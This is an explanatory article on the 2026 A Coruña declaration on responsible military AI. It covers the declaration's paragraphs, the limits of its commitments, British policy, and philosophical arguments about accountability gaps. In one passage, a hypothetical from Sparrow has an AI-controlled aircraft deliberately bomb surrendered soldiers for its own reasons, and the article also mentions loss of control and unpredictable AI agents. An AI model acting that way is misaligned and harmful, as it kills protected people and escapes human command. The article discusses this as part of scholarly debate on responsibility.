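# The 20 principles of the REAIM 2026 A Coruña declaration on military AI

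## The A Coruña summit and its list of principles

The A Coruña declaration, formally "REAIM Pathways to Action", is a non-binding statement on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of international summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Thirty-five states endorsed the declaration on 5 February 2026, at the end of the third summit; neither the United States nor China was among them. The list of endorsing states on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *A Coruña Declaration* has since grown to 45.

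Spain hosted the summit on 4 and 5 February in A Coruña, a port city in the country's north-west. The Spanish foreign and defence ministries organised it with help from the Dutch and South Korean governments. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS*, Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries. The ministry's closing press release, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), counted more than 1,500 registered participants and more than 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations". *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), published in the defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, put attendance at over 1,000 people from some 85 delegations. Reuters reported 85 countries, the source of the common phrase "35 of 85". If some of the 85 delegations came from international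 organisations, fewer than 85 states attended, and the share that endorsed the text was a little higher than the phrase suggests.

The two-day summit combined diplomacy with a trade fair and an academic conference. *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), the organisers' programme from the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists panels on artificial general intelligence and human control, AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and predictive maintenance, as well as an exhibition of AI products. Bad weather prevented the Spanish foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, from attending, so a senior ministry official, Alberto Ucelay, led the closing ceremony.

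### Basic terms

The declaration contains no definitions, and five terms in it or around it need one.

*Military AI* means any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. Most of these uses do not involve firing a weapon. For example, a program that predicts when a helicopter will need a new part is military AI, and the declaration covers it.

A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends something, such as a target, but leaves the decision to a person. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Real cases can be hard to classify. *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026), the Dutch defence minister's speech to the summit, describes Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, in which 117 drones trained to recognise the aircraft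 "navigated autonomously, identified their targets, and struck with precision". The classification of these drones depends on whether a person still approved each strike, which Brekelmans did not specify. The declaration has an operative paragraph on decision-support systems (paragraph 12) but none specifically on autonomous weapons, which appear only in paragraph 3, in the name of a UN expert group.

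*International humanitarian law* (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. It applies to AI-enabled weapons as it does to other weapons.

The *life cycle* of a system runs from planning and design through testing and use to retirement. The declaration uses the phrase throughout because engineers and buyers make many of the choices that determine how a system behaves in combat, often years before a soldier switches it on.

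### The Hague and Seoul

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague in February 2023 and drew some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The resulting Call to Action was mainly meant to put the subject on the political agenda. In it, the endorsing governments admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what AI will do to military affairs (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). They call for better knowledge of its benefits, risks and limits, including some "myth busting", and commit to working to keep humans responsible where AI shapes decisions. More than 50 countries endorsed it. At the summit, the Dutch also announced the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that published its report, "Responsible by Design", in September 2025.

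The Seoul summit followed in September 2024. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that representatives of more than 90 states attended and 61 states supported the outcome, the Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint has 20 numbered paragraphs in three parts (REAIM, 2024). Paragraphs 1 to 6 cover international peace and security, including weapons of mass destruction. Paragraphs 7 to 12 cover the responsible use of AI, and paragraphs 13 to 20 cover future governance, including dialogue, help for developing countries and the handling of data.

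Paragraph 9 is the core of the Blueprint. It holds six principles:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- Their use must comply with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those that stem from biased data.
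- Humans should stay appropriately involved, with measures that relate to judgement and control over the use of force.
- Relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces.

Nearly all of this sets goals for defence ministries, with few practical steps for meeting them. Paragraph 10 of the Blueprint mentions tools such as testing protocols, training programmes and oversight mechanisms, but the states commit only to discussing them further.

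### What A Coruña was meant to add

Spain wanted the third summit to close that gap. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* page states the aim as "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to turn agreed principles into measures with a tangible effect. Brekelmans said in A Coruña, "Now we must move from theory to practice." The organisers had first planned to hold the summit in the second half of 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, suggests that governments lost some momentum during the delay.

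The three sponsoring governments (Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands) spent 2025 on preparation. With France, Kenya and Pakistan as partners they held five regional consultations:

- Asia-Pacific, in Seoul, on 20 and 21 May
- Europe and North America, in Geneva and online, on 5 June
- West Asia and the Middle East, in Islamabad, on 17 and 18 June
- Africa, in Nairobi, on 27 and 28 August
- Latin America and the Caribbean, in New York and online, on 8 and 9 December

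The United States took part in the Geneva meeting, so a lack of contact with the process does not explain its later refusal to endorse the declaration. The Latin American meeting also covered police work, border security and organised crime, because these are the pressing security problems for many governments in the region.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the discussions. Its researcher Yasmin Afina attended all five meetings and gives the fullest record of them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. At each meeting, governments first described their own policies and good practices, then looked back at the earlier summits and explained why they had or had not endorsed the documents, and finally set out what they wanted from A Coruña.

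Each meeting also included a tabletop exercise based on a fictional scenario. Participants acted as buyers and ranked the assurances they would want before acquiring three kinds of capability: AI for electronic warfare, swarms of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and decision-support systems. They then dealt with an incident involving AI and discussed how to keep a crisis from growing. The exercise showed how much accountability depends on mundane things such as user interfaces, purchasing guidelines and documentation.

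Afina found that threats, legal traditions and technical capacity differ too much between regions for a single path to responsible military AI to suit them all. But participants across the regions agreed on the need to comply with international law, reduce risk, work more closely with industry and, above all, have practical tools for putting principles into effect. They also stressed the gap between states that have the expertise, data and infrastructure to govern these systems and states that lack them. Many governments said they would rather negotiate with other states inside the United Nations than in an initiative outside it, which is a problem for REAIM because it is not a UN process.

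Much of this reappears in the declaration. Paragraph 18 covers documentation, paragraph 24 covers capacity-building, and paragraphs 25 to 28 cover industry. Paragraphs 19 and 27 mention user interfaces. The consultations probably shaped the drafting, though the overlap does not prove it.

### The introductory paragraphs

Paragraphs 1 to 7 set out why the endorsing states think the subject matters and where REAIM fits among other efforts.

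In paragraph 1 the states recognise that responsible use of military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". They name three benefits, provided that forces apply the technology appropriately throughout its life cycle: less exposure of personnel to danger, better protection of civilians, and faster and better-informed decisions, which can help forces comply with the law. The paragraph then lists four risks: miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. The Blueprint's longer list also included arms races and a lower threshold for going to war, but not loss of control. The addition of loss of control fits with paragraph 11, where the states mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as advances that could outrun existing methods of checking AI systems.

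Paragraphs 2 and 5 describe REAIM as "State-led" but open to industry, researchers and civil society, and as a place to develop and test ideas that can feed into other processes. Paragraph 3 lists those processes, which include a report by the UN Secretary-General, two General Assembly resolutions on military AI (79/239 of 2024 and 80/58 of 2025), and the group of governmental experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms.

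In paragraph 4, the states "take note" of the Global Commission's report, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge it without adopting it. RSIS finds only two of the report's five core recommendations in the declaration. Paragraph 6 covers capacity-building, which means helping states that lack the people or institutions to write and apply their own rules.

In paragraph 7, the states say they are convinced that the time has come to put the principles of The Hague and Seoul into operation, and they "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take the steps in the paragraphs that follow. The invitation extends to companies, universities, civil society and international organisations as well as states, but in practice many of the steps, such as legal reviews of weapons or rules of engagement, fall mainly to governments and their armed forces.

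### The operative paragraphs

The 21 operative paragraphs, 8 to 28, stand under four headings. The table gives each one's subject and its opening verb.

| Paragraph | Subject | Opening verb |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal frameworks and general practices** | | |
| 8 | Compliance with international law | Uphold |
| 9 | "Responsible by design" approach | Develop and promote |
| 10 | Accountability of states and individuals | Ensure |
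| 11 | Reliability, security and other technical challenges | Recognise |
| 12 | Human judgement and decision-support systems | Emphasise |
| **National level** | | |
| 13 | Involvement and training of personnel | Ensure |
| 14 | Risk assessments | Consider |
| 15 | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Promote |
| 16 | Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods | Conduct |
| 17 | Protection of data | Strengthen |
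| 18 | Audit trails and documentation | Maintain |
| 19 | Operational requirements and procedures | Identify and adopt |
| 20 | Chains of command and control | Encourage |
| 21 | National focal point | Encourage |
| **International level** | | |
| 22 | Shared understandings of AI functions | Develop |
| 23 | Confidence-building measures | Undertake |
| 24 | Capacity-building | Promote |
| **Industry, academia and civil society** | | |
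| 25 | Joint initiatives and foundational research | Participate in and support |
| 26 | Contact with national industries | Further engage |
| 27 | Human-machine interaction and interfaces | Invite |
| 28 | Future REAIM work with industry | Call on |

Several of these paragraphs are closer to practice than the Blueprint. In Seoul, the states wished to "encourage the development of effective legal review procedures"; paragraph 16 of the new text calls on states to conduct the reviews. The Blueprint included testing in a list of things to discuss, while the new text gives it its own paragraph, which advises tying each system to the uses for which it has been tested. The new text also adds a familiarisation phase to training, before operational use. The Blueprint has no direct counterpart to the audit trails of paragraph 18 or the national focal point of paragraph 21 (a "Chief Responsible AI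 Officer", for instance).

The progress is uneven, though. Paragraph 10 largely restates the Seoul principle that humans, not machines, bear responsibility. Paragraphs 11 and 12 open by calling for recognition and emphasis, which a government can give without changing anything.

### The number 20

The figure of 20 principles comes from a Reuters report, which Dawn carried as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). It said that 35 countries "signed a commitment to 20 principles on AI". The trade publication Capacity repeated the number in *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), calling the text a "20-point declaration". However, Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, for the German technology site heise, called it a list of recommendations and gave no total.

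The text on the Spanish foreign ministry's website does not contain a list of 20 principles. Reuters seems to have worked from the same text or a similar one. Its report quotes the words "where consistent with national security", which appear in paragraph 23(a), and mentions chains of command (matching paragraph 20), risk assessments (14), testing (15) and training (13).

The number 20 may come from the Seoul Blueprint, the declaration's predecessor, which has 20 numbered paragraphs. Or someone may have counted paragraphs 8 to 27 of the A Coruña text and left out paragraph 28, which concerns future REAIM hosts. No known draft or official statement supports either guess.

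"Principles" is also a loose description. Two of the declaration's headings contain the phrase "recommendations for the operationalization of REAIM principles", and according to paragraph 7, those principles are in the 2023 and 2024 documents. Most of what the states endorsed in A Coruña is a set of steps for applying them, numbered only by paragraph.

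## What endorsing the declaration commits a state to

Endorsing the declaration creates no new legal obligations for a state. It does create a political commitment, but a more limited one than much of the coverage suggests, because the endorsing states framed the operative paragraphs as an invitation and used soft verbs in several of the most important ones.

### Political commitments, treaties and customary law

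A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith. A state usually has to ratify a treaty, often after a vote in parliament, before the treaty binds it. A state that breaks a treaty must stop the violation and make reparation for the damage.

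Customary law arises without a written document, when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds even states that never agreed to it, except those that objected persistently while it was forming. The ban on attacking civilians is both customary and treaty law, so a government cannot escape it by staying out of a treaty.

A political commitment is a public undertaking that states do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may lose trust and influence, but it has no legal duty to repair the damage, and other states gain no legal claim against it. Whether an undertaking is binding depends more on the state's intention than on the document's title. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended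 them to be. Nobody could plausibly read such an intention into the A Coruña text, which has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal and does not contain the words "commit", "shall" or "must".

### An invitation to act

Paragraph 7 begins a sentence inviting "all stakeholders, as applicable", and each of paragraphs 8 to 28 completes it. In paragraph 16, for example, the endorsing states invite everyone concerned, themselves included, to conduct legal reviews, but they do not promise to conduct them.

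The phrase "as applicable" lets each government judge which steps concern it. The list does not divide the work among defence ministries, software companies and universities, which all receive the same 21 paragraphs. The endorsing states plainly refer to themselves only in paragraph 26, on contact with "our respective national industrial ecosystems".

Endorsement carries some commitment, though readers have to infer it. Other governments can reasonably take a state's endorsement as acceptance of the steps the declaration invites, and a government that publicly invites the world to keep audit trails but keeps none itself is open to a charge of hypocrisy. A few sentences are also direct statements rather than invitations. In paragraph 12, for example, the states declare that human involvement "should be appropriate" to the circumstances.

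### How firm the verbs are

The verbs in the invitation vary considerably in strength. The table groups the operative paragraphs by what a government would have to do to act on them.

| Strength | Paragraphs and verbs | What acting on them takes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 uphold; 10 and 13 ensure; 16 conduct; 17 strengthen; 18 maintain; 19 identify and adopt | A result or activity that an outsider could in principle check |
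| Effort | 9 develop and promote; 15 and 24 promote; 22 develop; 25 participate in and support; 26 further engage | Some work towards a goal, with no stated amount |
| Attitude or encouragement | 11 recognise; 12 emphasise; 14 consider; 20 and 21 encourage; 23 undertake, but "on a voluntary basis"; 27 invite; 28 call on | A statement, a discussion or an optional step |

The declaration is inconsistent in how strongly it words its commitments. In paragraph 10 the states ask everyone to "ensure" accountability, but in paragraph 20 they only "encourage" the clear chains of command that would show who was accountable. Paragraph 18 uses "maintain" for documentation, while paragraph 20 uses "consider". Paragraph 14 is odder, because its wording has governments only "consider" risk assessments but then "regularly update" them.

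Qualifiers also loosen the principles that use direct verbs. Training should be "appropriate" (13), and rules of engagement matter "where relevant" (19). Legal reviews should be consistent with "relevant national laws and procedures" (16), which lets each state keep its existing procedure.

Press summaries often overstate what endorsement commits a state to. Reuters reported that states "signed a commitment to 20 principles", but governments endorsed the text without signing it as they would a treaty, and what Reuters calls a commitment is an invitation in the text. Reuters also listed four of the steps together, although the declaration uses a different verb for each: "ensure" for training, "promote" for testing, "consider" for risk assessments and "encourage" for chains of command. Specialists make similar mistakes. RSIS finds the Global Commission's recommendation for national policies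 that "guarantee human responsibility" in paragraphs 12, 15, 19, 20 and 21, but the verbs there are "emphasise", "promote", "identify and adopt", "encourage" and "encourage" again, none of which amounts to a guarantee.

### What already binds states

Paragraph 8 uses the firmest verb in the declaration, "uphold", but adds no new duty. It concerns compliance with "applicable international law", including IHL and human rights law, "as required", so a state that endorses it is bound by the same rules as before February 2026. The United States and China declined to endorse the text, and their legal obligations are the same as if they had endorsed it. Paragraph 16 also largely repeats existing law, at least for parties to the 1977 treaty that already requires reviews of new weapons.

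The mention of human rights law may still be useful. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, describe the first UN informal exchange on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. They report that most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies but said little about what it requires, and that officials mostly treated it as an ethical consideration. They object that ethical principles "cannot substitute for the application of law", and argue that mass surveillance to build a training dataset engages the rights to privacy and non-discrimination whether or not the finished system is ever used on a battlefield. Paragraph 8 supports their argument, since its reference to human rights law covers the whole life cycle. It is also a small piece of evidence of what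 the endorsing states believe the law to be, and such beliefs help to form customary law.

The requests that go beyond existing legal duties are mostly organisational, such as audit trails, a focal point and a familiarisation phase for operators. Suppose an endorsing state buys targeting software, discusses a risk assessment, decides against one for lack of time, and later kills civilians in a strike that the software recommended. The state has complied with the literal wording of paragraph 14, because it considered an assessment. IHL separately requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Skipping the assessment might count heavily against the planners under that rule, but it would count just as heavily if their state had not endorsed the declaration.

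### The case for non-binding texts

Supporters of such texts argue first that they are quick to adopt. A document that creates no obligations needs no ratification, so a government can endorse it at the summit where it appears. REAIM produced three such documents between February 2023 and February 2026. The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has existed since 2016, but Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group was still working on "a set of elements for an instrument", a preliminary to a treaty.

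A critic can answer that REAIM is quick because endorsement commits states to so little, and that governments haggle over treaties because the words will bind them. REAIM is also slower than it looks. Afina records that at UNIDIR's 2025 consultations, governments said endorsement can require clearance at several levels, and that a few had seen the Seoul Blueprint only at the summit itself. Speed still counts in REAIM's favour, because armed forces are buying military AI now and a treaty that arrives in ten years will not help officials who have to write contracts this year.

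Another premise is that non-binding texts shape national policy and procurement. A ministry drafting its first AI doctrine or tender can borrow from a list of principles that other governments have accepted, and staff who want more testing can cite it against colleagues who want less. But governments may instead be endorsing what they already do. The evidence on this question comes below.

Supporters also argue that soft texts can precede law. States may follow a recommended practice until they come to regard it as obligatory, or treaty drafters may adopt the text's wording. Joris and colleagues point to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text that various UN bodies have endorsed and built into their own work. But a soft text can also take the place of law. Just Security describes states with strong militaries and advanced AI as cautious about new law or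 opposed to it, and such a government can cite its endorsement as proof that voluntary norms are enough. The declaration is a weak basis for customary law in any case, because a state that carries out a risk assessment after others invited it to consider one is hardly acting from a sense of legal duty.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that nobody checks whether states follow the declaration, since it sets up no reporting system, review body or deadline. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations worried that states might apply the earlier texts unevenly and at their own discretion because these were not binding, particularly as they did not set different expectations for states that can develop advanced AI and states that cannot. They also noted that REAIM has no way to preserve its institutional memory as the responsible officials in each government change jobs.

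Regular summits allow some monitoring of progress, because governments can question one another there. Kenya has announced that it will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security. But governments will review progress at a summit only if someone puts it on the agenda. In paragraph 28, the endorsing states ask future hosts to strengthen links with industry, but they don't ask them to collect reports.

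Critics add that a state faces no penalty for ignoring the text. This is true, but many arms treaties carry no automatic penalty either, and the sanctions for breaking IHL, including criminal trials, remain in place whatever happens to the declaration. A stronger objection is that a state can easily abandon a political commitment. The United States once led its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, then suspended its efforts despite "considerable traction among like-minded states", as Just Security notes. It was able to stop without the formal notice and waiting period that leaving a treaty normally requires.

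Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, asks whether such agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful nations sideline them. This worry would be serious for a ban or a numerical limit, because a state that disarms alone makes itself vulnerable. But most of the declaration's recommendations, such as training operators and testing software, bring a force some benefit even if its rivals ignore them. They also take time, and in an arms race that may be enough to make a government cut corners.

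Lastly, endorsement may serve as cover for inaction, because a minister asked what the government is doing about military AI can simply name the declaration. But in the consultations, states that already had a national policy or position said that it made endorsement easier, while states without one gave its absence as a major reason for holding back. If endorsement provided easy cover, governments with nothing else to show should have been the first to endorse. The finding is also a problem for the declaration's supporters, because endorsement cannot have produced policies that already existed.

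### What states reported to UNIDIR

The best general evidence of national change comes from the same consultations, where participants said the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their internal thinking and their work on national strategies. Some said REAIM discussions had contributed to legal reviews of weapons and had brought separate institutions together on secure data practices and certification. Many African strategies that touch on military AI date from 2024 and 2025, which participants took as a sign that the 2024 regional consultations had raised awareness.

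The evidence supports a more modest claim than Afina's conclusion that REAIM acted as a catalyst. Governments assessed REAIM at meetings that its organisers had convened, and two of the organisers, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study. The summary does not name the states or identify a clause that any of them copied. The timing in Africa is consistent with REAIM's influence, but also with the worldwide rush to write AI strategies after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Participants also gave much of the credit to the meetings, which a government can attend without endorsing anything. All five consultations took place before the A Coruña summit, so they are evidence only of the effects of earlier summits.

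### The United Kingdom

Britain endorsed the declaration, but much of its published policy on military AI is older. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) traces that policy to five ethical principles from 2022, before REAIM began. A detailed directive, the ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), followed in November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. It presents responsible AI partly as a way for NATO allies to trust one another's systems. Each major organisation within the ministry had also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Britain therefore had several officials in roles close to the focal point in paragraph 21 months before the A Coruña summit.

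The Ministry of Defence was already rethinking this policy when the delegations met in A Coruña. Its *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that in December 2025 officials briefed an advisory panel on the need for a refresh, citing changes since 2022, the arrival of ChatGPT and the government's Strategic Defence Review. The declaration did not prompt the policy refresh, but it may still influence the result.

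Four months after the summit, the UK defence secretary and the heads of the armed forces and the ministry wrote to all defence staff. Their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), promises training, a plan for doctrine and tactics, ways to evaluate any model rapidly, and a legal and ethical framework. These promises overlap with the declaration, but the letter mentions neither it nor REAIM. The priorities also differ. Paragraph 13 of the declaration says operators should learn a system's limitations as well as its capabilities, while the letter calls for a cultural shift "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI". Its main demand is that Britain adopt AI faster than its adversaries.

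Two critiques of British policy on military AI appeared in October 2026. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report that the government is spending over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030 and has made new AI agreements with Ukraine and the United States. They warn that such rapid investment could undermine British security without guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces use AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards.

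Britain could admit nearly all of this and still be in line with the declaration. Under paragraph 15, governments should promote testing but need not make it mandatory, and under paragraph 23 they may withhold information for national security reasons. British rules are also somewhat flexible. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that JSP 936 requires performance to be monitored "at an appropriate rate", although a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

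On 12 October a Conservative MP, Stuart Anderson, asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The government's reply of 20 October, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists a UN resolution, the UN Secretary-General's report, work with NATO and British co-sponsorship of "the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process". It omits the declaration, which was then eight months old. This partly fits the charge that the declaration provides cover for inaction, although the minister cited the REAIM process, rather than the declaration, as evidence of Britain's work.

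No other endorsing state is known to have cited the declaration in a national policy since February 2026. Ten months is a short time to write military doctrine, much of which stays secret, and a ministry can follow the declaration without naming it. A citation would also be weak evidence that the declaration had changed a state's practice. Better evidence would be a contract or training manual that a government had changed to include one of the newer requests, such as the familiarisation phase before operational use.

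## Human responsibility and the chain of command

In paragraph 10 of the declaration, the endorsing states ask everyone to ensure that "States and individuals remain accountable" for their decisions, including both actions and omissions, throughout the life cycle of a military AI system. They add that legal and ethical responsibility falls on people and governments, not on "machines and algorithms", and that nobody should create "accountability gaps". The declaration does not define this last term, which usually means a case in which an armed force does harm and no person or state can properly answer for it.

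Omissions matter because they often cause failures with military software, as when a technician does not refresh a database or an officer does not check a second source. In law, however, an omission counts only if someone had a duty to act. Paragraph 10 creates no such duties, since it ties accountability to the "respective obligations under international law" of each state and person. Those obligations are heavy for an officer who plans attacks but light for a procurement official or a software engineer, whose decisions paragraph 10 also covers.

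The view that machines cannot bear responsibility predates the declaration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which include the United States and China, have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". But a machine's inability to bear responsibility does not prove that some human is responsible. If a machine kills someone and neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen or prevented the death, perhaps nobody is responsible. Philosophers have made this argument since 2004, and paragraph 10 accepts one of its premises. Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on the kind of responsibility in question.

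### Four kinds of responsibility

*State responsibility* arises when conduct attributable to a state breaches international law. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, counts as the state's own. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, conclude that when a military command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action. They warn lawyers against using Article 8, which covers non-state groups and requires "effective control". In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that financing, equipping and selecting targets for a rebel force did not meet that test. Attribution under Article 4 does not depend on intent or knowledge, although some of the rules that a state can break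 depend on what its officers knew or could have found out.

*Individual criminal responsibility* normally requires a guilty mind. For most crimes before the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge. According to a doctoral thesis by Kolomeitz (2023), the drafters of the court's statute excluded recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. Neither standard covers negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. National law may go further, and military courts can often punish negligence as a breach of duty.

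*Command responsibility* makes a superior answer for crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the ICC's founding treaty, applies to a military commander who knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that forces under his or her effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The ICC can therefore convict a commander for negligence that would not be enough to convict the soldier who fired. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeals chamber set a higher bar for convicting superiors in the Blaškić case, where it rejected a negligence standard and required information that had actually put the superior on notice. Malik and colleagues quote its finding that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

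A person has *moral responsibility* for something if they deserve praise or blame for it. A commander may deserve blame for a death without having committed a crime. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Ignorance is an excuse only if the person was not at fault for it.

### The argument for an accountability gap

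The classic argument comes from two papers. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the way people share out responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for using it. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame; if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases responsibility goes with control. Matthias then argues, in effect, as follows:

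1. It is just to hold people responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a free choice between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules on which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control its behaviour.
3. People often cannot supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
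4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs that people can check cannot do the same work.

The conclusion is that nobody can justly answer for a growing class of machine actions.

Matthias illustrates the premise about learning with an imagined rover on Mars. The rover photographs each stretch of ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks programmers lose control in stages. They can read a conventional program line by line, but they can only probe a neural network with test inputs, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve.

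This premise fits some military systems better than others. If a force trains, tests and freezes an image classifier before delivery, it does not learn in the field, and soldiers will use the same model that the testers examined. Matthias's standard of prediction also seems too high. He dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote because a good error rate does not rule out errors. But an artillery officer is responsible for firing shells despite knowing only their likely spread, not where each one will land.

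Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to weapons and added a moral rule about war. In his example, an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify the attack. A human who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument has four premises:

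1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot answer for the attack, because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer cannot answer for it, because orders do not determine what such a weapon does.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine.

He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

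He bases his premise about war on respect for the enemy. He writes that killing people when no one will answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The programmers may still be at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong target, the buyer took on that risk. He grants that commanders answer for inaccurate weapons such as long-range artillery, but denies that this responsibility extends to a weapon that really chooses its targets. He concludes that docking the machine's wages, imprisoning it or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a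 way that moved people to sympathy.

Sparrow's closest comparison for military robots is child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them, but too little moral understanding to deserve punishment. He expects the robots to stay in this position for the foreseeable future. An army can decree that commanders are responsible, but it then risks punishing them for something they could not control.

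Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but he partly qualifies this with the example of a fighter pilot who relies on decision-support software to turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still blame the pilot if the icon is wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises the same concern about newer decision-support systems and calls for clear legal rules on what operators and designers must each do to prevent, detect and remedy harm. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, worry about AI agents that plan their own actions inside battlefield management systems. Unprogrammed behaviour by these agents could lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting, even with a person at the end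 of the process.

### Replies to the argument

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly intuit that someone should bear. A critic can therefore look for the missing responsibility or deny that any is missing. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) maps both kinds of response for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

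Command responsibility gives armies an obvious answer to Sparrow's premise that officers cannot be held responsible for a weapon whose choices they do not determine. Officers do not determine every act of their soldiers either, but they are held responsible for how they deploy and supervise them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Oimann discusses, compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision.

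This is plausible as a moral claim, but the legal doctrine of command responsibility fits badly. It requires that a subordinate commit a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. Oimann points out that commanders also train their soldiers, whereas other people largely shape the behaviour of a weapon's software. *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023) examines whether a commander can have effective control over a non-human subordinate at all. Malik and colleagues observe that a system that acts at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

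A more promising reply is that people can be responsible for the decision to deploy. An officer who knows that a system sometimes fails in unforeseeable ways, and sends it into a town anyway, has made an ordinary human decision under risk. This reply challenges Matthias and Sparrow's shared assumption that people can answer for a harm only if they could control or predict that particular harm. Matthias himself allows that the maker of a self-learning lift might be responsible for *selling* it without proper warnings, even if nobody could have predicted that it would strand a particular passenger. But the officer then answers only for taking the risk, which is a lesser wrong than the killing, and if the risk was reasonable, the officer may have done no wrong at all.

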